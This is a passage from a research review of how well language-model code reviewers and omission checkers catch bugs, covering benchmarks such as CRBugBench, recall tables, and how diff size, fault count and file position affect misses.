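How the verdicts are combined into a decision also matters. Averaging them hides a serious omission, because a note that should contain 38 facts and lacks one still has 97% coverage, and sound notes often lack a minor fact or two. At a false alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average caught 7.6% of the notes with an omission. Using the same verdicts to flag any note that lacked a critical fact caught 20.6%.

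Paired discrimination overstates how well all these methods work, because a real checker has no sound version of the same note to compare with. The next table shows how they did on single notes.

| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Sound notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score, asked eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Overall yes or no, asked eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
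| Separate steps: list the facts, check each, flag if a critical one is missing | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt with reasoning: list the facts, then check each | 36.9% | 6.2% |

At a tolerable false alarm rate, the best method flagged 36.9% of the faulty notes. It did better on omissions that the benchmark graded critical, at 58.9%. But it returns only a score, so a person would still have to find the missing fact. The method with separate steps names the missing fact but costs about ten times as much per note.

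Both methods almost always failed when the note repeated the missing fact elsewhere. The separate steps also made the checker worse at spotting added or altered content, where its paired discrimination fell to 0.66, so a team would need another check for those changes. The thresholds did not carry over to real notes, where the single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a known omission but also 44.2% of those in which an earlier audit had found no fault. After the researchers reset its threshold, it flagged 32.2% and 5.2%, respectively.

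### Lists and tests for code

Guo and colleagues deleted one piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches, leaving code that still ran. Without a hint, GPT-4.1 caught 53% of these omissions and Llama 3.1 8B caught 7%. When the prompt named the missing piece, both models caught all 15. An empty section in the same place did not have this effect, so the improvement came from naming the missing piece.

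In real use, nobody knows in advance what is missing. A consultation transcript contains most of what the note should record, but a task description may be far less complete. For example, "Retry payments when the bank is slow" leaves out the risk of duplicate charges. A model that lists the requirements has to identify that risk itself, and it will also propose requirements that don't apply.

Guo and colleagues found that such lists lead to many false alarms. They first gave reviewers an organised but unverified summary of each patch, which included the task's requirements and possible omissions. They then replaced this with evidence that included the results of SWE-bench's own tests. The table covers four of their six reviewers on 122 patches, 90 of them defective.

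| Reviewer | Recall, unverified list | False alarm rate, unverified list | Recall, test results | False alarm rate, test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

With the unverified list, two of these reviewers rejected sound patches slightly more often than defective ones. GPT-4.1 was only a little better, rejecting 69% of the defective patches and 62% of the sound ones.

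The right-hand columns show the most a reviewer could achieve. The researchers used the same tests to decide which patches were defective, so a reviewer who saw the test results nearly had the answer. A team reviewing new code has no such tests.

A model can write the tests instead. Guo and colleagues built a system that generated a test for each patch, kept it only if it failed on the old code for the right reason, and then ran it on the new code. When no test was conclusive, Llama 3.1 8B reviewed the patch. On 121 patches, the system had a recall of 76% and a false alarm rate of 66%. Most of the false alarms came from the patches Llama reviewed.

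The generated tests were weak evidence of whether a patch was sound. Of the patches that failed their tests, 82% were defective, compared with 74% of all patches. Of those that passed, 30% were sound, compared with 26% overall. These comparisons are rough, because the patches with usable tests may have had a different mix of sound and defective code. Still, a passing test provides little evidence about behaviour it doesn't exercise, as with the shop's new test and the triple payment.

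## Finding known bugs in real pull requests

Guo and colleagues knew which patches were defective because SWE-bench supplies tests for each one. Most pull requests have no equivalent, so to measure a reviewer's recall on them, researchers must first decide what the reviewer should have found. Every common way of deciding this has a serious flaw.

### Choosing an answer key

The comments that human reviewers left at the time are the easiest answer key to obtain. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) gave eight models the diffs of 100 pull requests, and they raised 15% to 31% of the issues that people had flagged, though the paper's results table lists 21% for the lowest model. Correct points that no human had made did not count toward a model's recall, and nobody measured how many of the flagged issues a second human reviewer would have found.

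Human reviews miss many problems, so models have plenty of room to make such points. For *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 391 problems from the original reviews of 200 pull requests, had six models propose more, and asked 80 engineers to check the proposals. The list grew to 1,505, so the original reviews contained only about a quarter of the problems now known. Even the longer list includes only problems that those people or models noticed. The researchers then tested five models, all of which had helped to write the list, so the best recall, 47%, is probably inflated.

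Human reviewers also comment on many minor matters. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Code Review*, introduced the SWR-Bench benchmark and found that fewer than 15% of the changes reviewers requested affected what the software did. Most of the others concerned documentation, style or structure. Even after the researchers filtered out the most trivial requests, the best combination of tool and model had an F1 of only 19%. But the same tool, averaged over several models, found 55% of the requested changes to program logic and 4% of those to layout, so a tool can have a low overall score and still find a fair share of bugs.

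The *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses tests instead of comparing comments. It turns each human comment into a test that a computer can run, then gives the AI's review to a coding agent and checks whether the agent's revised code passes. Nobody has to judge whether two comments mean the same thing, but the tests still cover only the problems that humans raised. They can also reject a different fix for the same problem. One test required a particular type of text field, so it failed a review that had proposed a higher length limit instead.

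When experimenters plant faults, they know exactly which problems a reviewer should find, but planted faults tend to be easier to find than real ones. The cleanest evidence is from hardware design. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) compared real and synthetic bugs in the same 42 designs. The real bugs were mistakes that language models had made when writing the designs, and the synthetic ones were small mechanical changes, such as a swapped operator. Twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 synthetic ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a swapped operator is easy to notice because it is a single odd symbol, while a model's own mistake is surrounded by code that was generated to look right. Both miss rates are low partly because each reviewer had a full specification of one small module and only had to say whether the module was correct.

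Planted faults have other drawbacks. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) points out that inserting a fault may leave traces, such as a sudden change of style, that a model can use to find the fault. If the original code contained a real bug, reporting it counts as a false alarm.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a much larger gap between planted and real bugs. Their best model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an F1 of 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real pull requests. The second figure deserves little weight because the real pull requests were ones that fixed bugs, and the answer key marked the lines that each fix removed or changed. A model that correctly found nothing wrong with such a diff would have scored zero. On 50 other real pull requests, with an answer key of 136 human-selected comments, the same model's F1 was 0.364. That is less than half its score on planted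 bugs, though the two answer keys differ in more than the origin of the bugs.

Later bug fixes provide a third kind of answer key. When a user reports a bug and a programmer fixes it, the fix confirms that the bug was real and shows where it was. Researchers can then trace the bug to the pull request that introduced it and test whether an AI reviewer would have caught it there. This answer key includes only bugs that somebody found and thought worth fixing, so it can't be used to judge whether a reviewer's other comments on the same edit are right. For this reason, *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), which scores reviewers against the defects that a reference patch corrects, leaves out precision.

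### How CRBugBench traced its bugs

The most informative test of this kind so far is CRBugBench, which Yang, He and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft published in October 2026 in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* They built it to find out whether a project could run "lights-off", with AI both writing and reviewing the code and people hardly involved. They started from 106 popular, active open-source projects in five programming languages and collected two sets of bugs.

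The first set contains bugs that people caught before merging. The researchers looked for review comments in which a person pointed out a problem and the code's author then dealt with it. Automatic filters discarded comments that were very short, came from bots, were rejected, or were not about source code. The team sampled 8,639 of the remaining discussions, spread evenly over each project's history, and used a language model to remove complaints about style, naming, tests and similar matters, which left 865 bugs.

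Bugs that people found after merging took more detective work. The researchers collected pull requests that fixed a reported bug and worked backwards from each one with a standard method called SZZ:

1. List the lines that the fix deleted or altered.
2. Run `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last touched each line, to find out where those lines came from.
3. Match the commits to their pull requests, and pick the pull request that accounts for the largest share of the lines.

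Suppose a customer of the online shop complains about paying three times, and a programmer rewrites the retry loop. The command would show that the loop's original lines came from the pull request "Retry payments when the bank is slow", which would become the review task.

SZZ sometimes identifies the wrong edit, because `git blame` shows the last change to a line even if that change only tidied the code. The researchers therefore kept only the 12 cases per project with the clearest trail and had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether the suspected edit had introduced the bug. This check cut 1,168 cases to 736, and removing cases with vague or mismatched bug reports then left 689.

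The final public benchmark has 1,000 tasks from 98 projects, 500 from each set. The researchers also applied their method to two very large private repositories at one company, which gave 800 more tasks. They examined 40 bugs from their pipeline by hand and found that 37 were genuine and detectable from the available context. If the rest are similar, about one task in 13 is flawed, so even a perfect reviewer might score below 100%.

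For each task, an agent received the whole project as it stood before the edit, along with the diff, title and description. The researchers had deleted all later history so the agent could not look up the fix, and they did not tell it that the edit contained a bug. The agent could search the project and run code, and then listed its findings in order of severity.

Three models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Flash) then judged by majority vote whether any finding described the known bug. The researchers used a panel from three companies instead of a single model because two of the judges were also being tested. On 40 reviews that the researchers judged themselves, the panel's agreement with them had a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

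### How many bugs the agents caught

The main measure is recall within the top five, or the share of tasks where the agent's first five findings include the known bug. All the models in the table ran in GitHub's Copilot command-line tool with its standard review prompt.

| Model | Bugs people found before merging | Bugs people found after merging | Average | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
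| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 71.9% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 58.3% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 55.9% | $0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.3% | 47.8% | 55.6% | $2.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 47.7% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 44.1% | $0.13 |

Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. This is fast progress on a realistic task, but Opus 5, the best reviewer in the test, still missed more than a quarter of the bugs that people found.

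Every model did worse on the bugs that people found after merging. This makes sense, because those bugs had already got past any review the project had, while a reviewer had found the others by reading the same edit. If a team uses the AI to check edits that a person has already reviewed, most of the remaining bugs will be of the harder kind, so 64.2% is the better guide. The benchmark can't show whether AI reviewers beat human ones, because half of its bugs are by definition ones that a human reviewer caught.

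The limit of five findings explains only some of the misses. Raising it to ten increased Opus 5's recall to 86.0% for the bugs found before merging and 68.6% for the harder bugs found later.

A newer benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, November 2026), gives a lower figure. It traced 174 bugs from SWE-bench to the pull requests that introduced them. The best systems caught about a third, and Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer whose workings Google does not disclose, caught 8.1%. But the other reviewers ran on older or smaller models, such as GPT-5.2, and could not open other files or run code. The benchmark also included only bugs that were still present after merging.

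GPT-5 mini caught 33.4% of the later-found bugs in CRBugBench and 33.7% of the bugs in CR-Bench-v2, where it could revise its first attempt. The set-ups differ too much for an exact comparison, but the similar results suggest that the gap between the benchmarks' reported rates, a third and nearly three quarters, comes more from the choice of models than from any conflict between the benchmarks.

CR-Bench-v2 also shows why small differences in scores may not mean much. Its three AI judges scored the same reviews and agreed on which systems did better, but disagreed on how well they did. Three human experts also disagreed when they sorted 60 comments into hits on the known bug, other valid suggestions and noise. Agreement between any two of them ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

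### Which bugs are hardest to catch

Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of a task relates to the chance of catching its bug, with the other features held constant. The results are odds ratios. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 60% chance of catching a bug means odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. An odds ratio of 0.591 multiplies those odds by 0.591, which lowers them to about 0.89, or a 47% chance (0.89 ÷ 1.89).

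| Feature of the task | Odds ratio | A 60% chance of catching the bug becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Larger diff (one standard deviation more changed lines, on a log scale) | 0.591 | 47% |
| One more kind of change in the same edit, such as tests or configuration | 0.795 | 54% |
| Edit that fixes another bug, compared with one that adds a feature | 0.521 | 44% |
| Bug visible in the diff itself | 2.621 | 80% |
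| Bug of high severity | 1.906 | 74% |
| Bug that affects usability, compared with one that makes a function work incorrectly | 0.454 | 41% |

Visibility in the diff has the largest ratio. Reviewers can confirm the less visible bugs only by looking at other files, knowing something about the project or running the code. In the shop's edit, the dropped check on the amount would probably count as visible, but the triple payment probably wouldn't because it depends on code outside the diff. The edit also mixes program code, a test and a configuration change, and such mixtures are associated with lower recall.

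The result for bug-fixing edits is less obvious. The researchers suggest that a reviewer focuses on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it might break. Programming language made no significant difference, and neither did project size once the model accounted for diff size. These are all associations, so an unrecorded feature could explain some of them.

Recall was as much as 25.5% lower on private code than on public code (apparently percentage points, since the paper uses the percent sign that way elsewhere). Only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% of the public ones, but this difference explained just 20% of the gap. The researchers think that models may also lack the specialised knowledge that company code requires. The public scores may also be too high, because the public bugs and their fixes have been on GitHub, in some cases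 since 2015, and models may have seen them in training. The researchers included private repositories partly because no model could have trained on them.

A company with its own large codebase should therefore not expect 71.9%. The researchers would support operation without human oversight only for narrow edits where a mistake would do little harm.

### Where the reviews went wrong

The benchmark records which files each agent opened, which makes it possible to see where the bugs got lost. Across six leading models, 95.6% of reviews opened the file that contained the bug, 80.2% made some finding about that file, and 56.2% described the bug correctly. Out of 100 reviews, then:

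- about 4 never opened the faulty file;
- about 15 opened it but reported nothing about it;
- 24 reported something about the file but missed the bug;
- 56 found the bug.

So only about a tenth of the misses happened because the reviewer didn't look in the right place. A team that measured coverage by the files its reviewer opened would get a figure close to 100%, even though the reviewer missed more than four in ten bugs. A comment on the right file is not strong evidence that the reviewer found the bug either. Claude Opus 5 commented on the faulty file in 91.9% of reviews but diagnosed the bug in only 75%.

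These figures can't fully separate failing to notice a change from failing to understand it. An agent may skim past the faulty line in a long file, or read the line and see nothing wrong with it. The researchers' close reading of 20 tasks suggests that lack of understanding is common, since catching many of the missed bugs required knowing how the rest of the project worked or how an outside library behaved.

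In a few cases the agents assumed the author was right. One edit to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, contained a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request's description both stated what the condition should do. The code did something else, but every model approved it. In an edit to Elasticsearch, a search engine, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code and checked other parts of the file against it.

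Running the code would expose some of these mistakes, but the agents rarely did so. Reading and searching took up 75% of their steps, and running code took up 8%. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (9.7% of steps against 6.9%), and its reviews were longer, with a median of 35 steps against 17. In one review, Opus 5 installed a set of programming tools and built a small test project to prove that a required file was missing from the finished software. In another, on the video downloader yt-dlp, it fetched about 25 archived web pages and reported that the new code worked on only two of the nine it tested. The yt-dlp review shows that the benchmark's restrictions on internet access had gaps, though the researchers audited the agents' records with AI help and found no cheating.

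There is little good evidence that adding code from outside the diff to the prompt helps models find the bugs that depend on it. All eight models in Kumar's SWE-PRBench scored lower overall when the prompt included surrounding code and outlines of the tests, although the prompt grew by only about a quarter. In AACR-Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that automatically retrieved code helped some models and harmed others. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's recall, for example, fell from 43% to 36% when a keyword search chose the extra code.

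Letting a model explore the project itself also has mixed results. It helped GPT-5 in Trębacz and colleagues' tests, but when Zhang and colleagues ran Claude 4.5 Sonnet as an agent, its recall was only 10%, compared with 43% when it saw just the diff. The agent was far more selective about what it reported, so the lower recall doesn't show that exploring made it worse at finding problems. CRBugBench didn't test its models without access to the project, so it's unclear how much that access contributed to their higher scores.

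### What extra effort buys

Yang and colleagues tried several ways to improve the same models' results. The table shows how much each one changed recall within the top five, averaged over the two sets of bugs, and how it affected cost.

| Change | Model | Effect on recall, in percentage points | Cost compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning effort raised from low to maximum | GPT-5.6 Luna | about +21 | 23 times |
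| Prompt that asks for a fuller list of findings | Claude Opus 4.8 | +5.8 | 1.1 times |
| Prompt that asks for a fuller list of findings | GPT-5.6 Sol | +5.3 | 0.9 times |
| Prompt that asks for a fuller list of findings | Claude Opus 5 | −0.8 | 1.1 times |
| Second agent that improves the first one's review | GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.2 | 2.1 times |
| Five separate reviews that another agent combines | GPT-5.6 Sol | +4.7 | 5.6 times |
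| Lead agent that sends out sub-agents | GPT-5.6 Sol | +1.2 | 3.6 times |

Longer reasoning had by far the largest effect, raising Luna's score from about 36% to 57%. It also made each review cost 23 times as much, but Luna was still much cheaper than Opus 5.

The new prompt was the best value. Copilot's standard prompt tells the model to report only important findings, so the model leaves out some real bugs. The researchers asked for a more comprehensive list, still in order of severity. This worked because the models are good at ranking. Of all the bugs they found, 89% were in their first three findings, so a longer list seldom pushed a real bug out of the top five. Opus 5 gained nothing, probably because it already wrote longer lists than the others. A prompt that improves one model's reviews may not help its successor.

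Using several agents together helped less than one might expect. Combining three reviews by Sol added 3.5 points, while combining reviews by three different models added only 2.5, at about the same cost. The sub-agents raised recall by 6.0 points on bugs found after merging but lowered it by 3.7 points on those found before.

Repeated reviews can still help a weaker reviewer a lot, because what a single review finds depends partly on chance. On SWR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues ran the same model five times and found that only 27 of the requested changes turned up in all five runs. Combining ten reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash raised its recall from 13.9% to 30.4%, which still missed most of the changes human reviewers had requested.

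### What CRBugBench leaves unmeasured

Each task in CRBugBench has one known bug, and a reviewer that catches it gets full marks even though the edit may contain others that nobody has found. Undiscovered bugs seem likely to be harder to spot than known ones, in which case the true recall is lower than 71.9%. No benchmark built from known bugs can measure how much lower. Opus 5 also made about six findings per review, most of which did not concern the known bug. Some were probably real bugs and others false alarms, and recall alone does not measure that trade-off.

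SZZ probably also leaves out many cases of missing code, because it starts from the lines that a fix deleted or altered. A fix for an omission often only adds lines, such as a forgotten check, so `git blame` has nothing to trace. The bugs found before merging don't depend on SZZ and may include more omissions, but the paper gives no separate figure for them. Its results are therefore weak evidence about omissions, which Guo and colleagues found to be the most common fault in an agent's failed patches.

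The filter for human comments also excluded those on configuration, since it kept only comments on source code. The researchers warn that their results may not hold for projects with a lot of configuration or generated code. The nearest evidence concerns instruction files such as `AGENTS.md`, which tell coding agents how to behave in a project and so work rather like settings. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) compiled 1,962 concerns from reviews of such files and ran three AI reviewers on the same pull requests. The reviewers had the full repository but raised only 1.3% to 3.9% of the concerns.

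That figure is very low, but it does not estimate how often AI reviewers miss configuration faults. Many of the concerns were matters of judgement, such as whether a rule was necessary, and the researchers counted a match only if the AI's review raised the same concern. One of the three reviewers ran on GPT-5.5, which caught 56% of the bugs in CRBugBench, so the type of file and the choice of answer key can evidently matter far more than the model.

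The newest model in CRBugBench dates from July 2026. Developers have since released others, including GPT-6 Astra, but no CRBugBench scores appear to have been published for them. They would probably do better, since scores rose 24 points in the previous five months. But a model with a higher score can still miss bugs that its predecessor caught. Opus 5 lost at most 1.2% of its predecessors' catches, while some upgrades between earlier models lost up to 8.9%.

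## How misses grow with size, number and position

CRBugBench scores a reviewer on one known bug per edit, but a real edit can contain several. A large edit also has more text to read and more places where a bug can appear. Bug count, text length and the range of possible positions tend to increase together, so when a reviewer misses more bugs in a large pull request, any of the three may be the cause. An experiment can separate their effects by changing one and keeping the others fixed, but few published studies do this.

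### Several faults in one file

*Beyond Single Bugs* comes closest to a clean test of how the number of faults affects misses. It used 1,000 GitHub files in each of four programming languages, all between 7,500 and 10,000 tokens long. A language model, Qwen2.5-32B, chose which of 25 common types of security weakness each file could plausibly contain. It then rewrote the file to include one, three, five or nine of them, under instructions to keep them subtle. Five models received the rewritten files, along with definitions of all 25 types, and had to name every type present but not say where the faults were.

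The table shows Qwen2.5-72B's results on files written in C. The third column is recall multiplied by the number of planted faults. The last column is how often the model would have found every fault if its chance of finding each one had stayed at 91% (0.91³ for three faults, for example).

| Planted faults per file | Recall | Faults found per file | Files with every fault found | The same, at a steady 91% |
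|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.0% | 0.9 | 91.0% | 91% |
| 3 | 54.8% | 1.6 | 22.6% | 75% |
| 5 | 44.1% | 2.2 | 8.4% | 62% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 3.5 | 5.2% | 43% |

Complete lists become rarer partly because each added fault is another chance to miss one. Even a reviewer whose recall never fell would find all nine faults in only 43% of files. The model's recall also fell. It found more faults as the number rose, so it did not stop at a fixed count, but it found a smaller share of them. The other models showed the same pattern in C. Llama 3.3 70B's recall fell from 94% on single faults to 46% on nine, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 90% to 30%.

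The size of the drop is doubtful because the paper describes no check that Qwen2.5-32B inserted all the faults it listed. If it inserted only five of nine, a reviewer that caught all five would score 56%. The first fault may also have suited the file best, and the ninth may have fit poorly and been harder to recognise.

The precision figures are also odd. Almost every type of weakness that Qwen2.5-72B named was one the researchers had planted, even though code from GitHub has weaknesses of its own. Either the scoring ignored answers naming unplanted weaknesses or the model was extremely cautious. If the model was cautious, a prompt that encouraged less certain answers might have helped it find some of the planted weaknesses it missed.

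The Python results don't fit the pattern. The four models with usable figures did worse on three faults than on one, but each then found a larger share of nine faults than of three. (The paper gives a fifth model, Mistral, identical figures for Python and C, so one set is probably a copying error.) Models that gave up after a few findings would not show this improvement. The models in AbsenceBench also went against the pattern, doing worse at finding deleted lines when fewer were missing. The safest conclusion is that a model that reliably finds one fault may not find all of several, and that the rate of decline depends heavily on the material.

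All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and no one appears to have repeated the experiment on newer ones. The nearest recent evidence is *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a security scanner. Its ten small JavaScript projects contain 44 vulnerabilities that the company's scanner reports. The language model with the highest recall found 81% of them. The best F1 was 75.4% overall but only 40.0% on the largest project. That project also has more code and a more complicated structure, so the gap can't be attributed to the number of faults. The scanner's perfect score isn't evidence of its accuracy, because its own findings were used as the answer key.

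Nearly half of the vulnerabilities that only the language models reported appeared in just one of five identical scans. Some of these were probably false alarms. But when a model's list changes that much between runs, there is little reason to believe that any one list is complete.

### Larger diffs and longer files

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* contains what looks like dramatic evidence on size. Kumar and colleagues grouped their 150 diffs by length and reported these F1 scores for Claude Haiku 4.5, their best model:

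| Lines in the diff | Number of diffs | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 92 | 0.657 |
| 10 to 50 | 10 | 0.800 |
| 50 to 150 | 34 | 0.070 |
| 150 to 600 | 14 | 0.043 |

The paper calls diff size the dominant predictor of performance and recommends splitting large pull requests, but its data can't support either claim. The benchmark combines 100 planted faults with 50 real bug fixes, and no diff with a planted fault is longer than 40 lines. Planted faults make up all but two of the 102 diffs in the first two rows, while all 48 diffs in the last two rows are real bug fixes. The sharp drop in performance at 50 lines therefore comes almost exactly where the diffs change from planted faults to real fixes.

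The real diffs also had the faulty answer key described earlier, so a reviewer could do badly on them at any length. Within each source, there is little sign of a size effect. The score for real diffs slips from 0.070 to 0.043, but both figures are close to zero and the second rests on 14 diffs. Among the short diffs, the longer ones did better. (Both short-diff scores are also below the 0.847 that the paper gives for planted faults overall, perhaps because it averaged them in a different way.)

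CRBugBench is better evidence because Yang and colleagues used only real bugs and still found that bugs in larger diffs had lower odds of being caught (odds ratio 0.591), after controlling for the other features they recorded. But large edits may differ from small ones in ways they did not record.

An experiment can avoid this problem by keeping the fault the same and changing the amount of code around it. Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025), in *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, did this with 15 real vulnerabilities, five from each of three common types of web security flaw. They put each vulnerability into files of 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 25,000 characters, padded with other code from the same project. At 40 characters per line, the longest files would be about 600 lines. They then asked six models, the newest being GPT-4o, to find the faulty line.

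The models found significantly fewer of the vulnerabilities as the files grew. The vulnerable code was the same each time, so this is direct evidence that extra text can make a model miss a vulnerability. But these models came out in 2023 and 2024, and they weren't good at the task to begin with. On a larger set of unaltered files, GPT-4o's recall ranged from 31% to 57% depending on the type of vulnerability.

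*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that the vulnerabilities Codex and Claude Code missed tended to be in longer files than the ones they found, even though these newer coding agents can search a project instead of reading it from top to bottom. Two specialised tools, IRIS and INFERROI, showed little sign of this pattern. They use conventional program analysis to reduce the code to a compact form, so the model has less to read. The general agents still had the highest recall and precision overall, so a team that switched to a specialised tool to avoid any effect of length could catch fewer vulnerabilities. The study compared different vulnerabilities, so length may not be the cause, as longer files may contain more difficult ones.

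### Comparing pieces that are out of order

Extra length hurts some reading tasks more than others. Singhal and colleagues explain the difference by counting how many small judgements each task requires as the material grows.

Suppose a reviewer has two copies of a text, each divided into 100 pieces, and wants to know what is missing from the second. If the pieces are in the same order, one pass of about 100 comparisons is enough. If someone has shuffled them, any piece in one copy might match any piece in the other, so the reviewer may need up to 100 × 100 = 10,000 comparisons. For *N* pieces, the work grows with *N* when the order is the same and with *N*² when it is shuffled, so doubling the length doubles the work in the first case and quadruples it in the second.

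Code review involves both kinds of work. A reviewer can check each changed line for an obvious mistake in one pass through the diff. Confirming that nothing disappeared when an agent moved twenty functions into new files is more like comparing the shuffled copies, and so is looking for changes that are harmless alone but dangerous together. A diff with *n* hunks contains *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs of hunks. The shop's payment edit has three hunks and therefore three pairs, and the pair made up of the retry loop and the shorter timeout causes the triple payment. An edit with 30 hunks has 435 pairs.

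Singhal and colleagues tested whether this affects language models in practice by running their small trained model, Qwen3.5-4B, on texts of increasing length. The work required grows in proportion to the length in 12 of the 22 tasks, and faster than that in the other 10.

| Type of task | Average score at 2,000 tokens | Average score at 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Work grows in proportion to length | 0.910 | 0.788 |
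| Work grows faster than length | 0.851 | 0.511 |

Scores fell by less than 0.1 on ten of the twelve simpler tasks, and by more than 0.1 on seven of the ten harder ones. The researchers also tested ten of the tasks at 128,000 tokens, four times the length of the longest training examples. At that length, the simpler tasks kept 28% to 100% of their 32,000-token scores, and the harder ones kept 4% to 14%.

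These numbers come from a model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind commercial reviewers, and none of the tasks involve reviewing code. The squared figure is also a worst case, because a program can match exact copies with an index instead of comparing every pair, and a reviewer that looks up where `gateway.send` gets its timeout can go straight to the right hunk. The results are more useful for deciding what to test, because a reviewer that can pick out single faults in a long diff may still be poor at finding conflicts between distant parts of it.

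Evidence from larger models is consistent with this. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and several open models on texts of about 128,000 tokens or more. Several did quite well on the easier versions of the tasks, but the performance of all the models fell sharply as the tasks became harder. A model's ability to accept a very long diff, or even to answer simple questions about it, is therefore weak evidence that the model can review it.

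An obvious way to reduce misses is to split the diff into parts. Sovrano and colleagues split 794 real vulnerable files this way, and recall was on average 37% higher than when models read each file whole. GPT-4o's recall on one type of flaw went from 31% to 41% when it read 500 characters at a time. The true benefit is probably smaller, because the researchers tried four chunk sizes and chose the best one for each model and type of flaw on the same files they used to measure recall. A model that answers separately for every chunk also gets many more guesses, which would raise recall even if it read the code no better.

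Splitting also increased false alarms. All the models flagged a database query as unsafe because the code that cleaned the user's input had ended up in a different chunk. The same loss of context can hide faults. If a team divides a 30-hunk diff into three batches of ten, each batch contains 45 pairs of hunks, for a total of 135. The other 300 pairs are split across batches, so a reviewer that sees one batch at a time can't notice conflicts between the hunks in those pairs. Splitting therefore suits finding faults that are visible on their own, but a team would need to review the whole edit as well to look for interactions.

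### File order and human reviewers

A file's position in a diff can affect how people review it. Most review tools list changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects and found that files further down the list received fewer comments. This held after they accounted for the number of changed lines and for test files, which often come late in the alphabet and attract fewer comments anyway.

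Fewer comments don't necessarily mean more missed bugs, so they also ran an experiment. They asked 106 participants, mostly software developers, to review an edit to five files of similar length. One file contained a condition that wrongly denied some customers a discount. Another lacked a `break` statement, which made one country's shipping cost too high. About half the participants saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the rest saw them in the opposite order.

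| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

When the file with the wrong condition came first, 34 participants found the bug and 22 missed it, which gives odds of 1.55. When it came last, 18 found it and 32 missed it, which gives odds of 0.56, or 64% lower. For the missing `break`, the difference was small enough to be chance. Participants kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, yet roughly three quarters said position had not affected whether they found the bugs. So file order can make a large difference to human reviewers without their noticing, but the experiment shows this for only one of the two bugs.

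*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) misreports the 64% figure. It cites the experiment as showing that reviewers were 64% more likely to catch a bug in the first file than one in the last, which confuses odds with probability and leaves out the bug for which there was no clear effect.

Their own study is much larger and finds a much weaker effect of file position. They collected 330,343 pull requests with more than one file, and counted a review as having missed a bug in a file if the next pull request to touch that file included a bug fix to it. The share of files with a missed bug rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. The correlation between position and missed bugs was 0.022, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

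Even that faint trend is hard to interpret. The definition counts more than half of all files as containing a missed bug, which suggests that it counts a lot of ordinary maintenance as missed bugs. Only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth position, so the comparison also mixes position with size. The rate of missed bugs varied irregularly with size. It was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and above 59% for the largest.

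Rahman and colleagues found a clearer effect on attention. Each extra file in a pull request lowered any given file's odds of receiving a comment by 8.7%. If that effect compounds steadily, ten extra files lower the odds by about 60% (0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Part of this drop would be expected if reviewers write a similar number of comments however many files there are. Even so, a lack of comments on a file is weaker evidence that the reviewer checked it carefully when the pull request has thirty files than when it has three.

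### Position effects in language models

None of this shows how an AI reviewer treats the last file. People get tired and run out of time, whereas a model that receives a whole diff has all of it available at once. An agent may not follow the displayed order, since it decides which files to open and when. Position can also affect models, but evidence for this has to come from studies of models.

In the most relevant experiment, Sovrano and colleagues varied the length of each file and moved the vulnerable code through it in steps of 500 characters. The models did worst when the code was towards the end of the longer files, whereas earlier research on long texts had often found a weak spot in the middle (the "lost in the middle" effect). Position had a stronger effect than length. When the models gave a wrong answer about a long file, they usually pointed to a line near the beginning.

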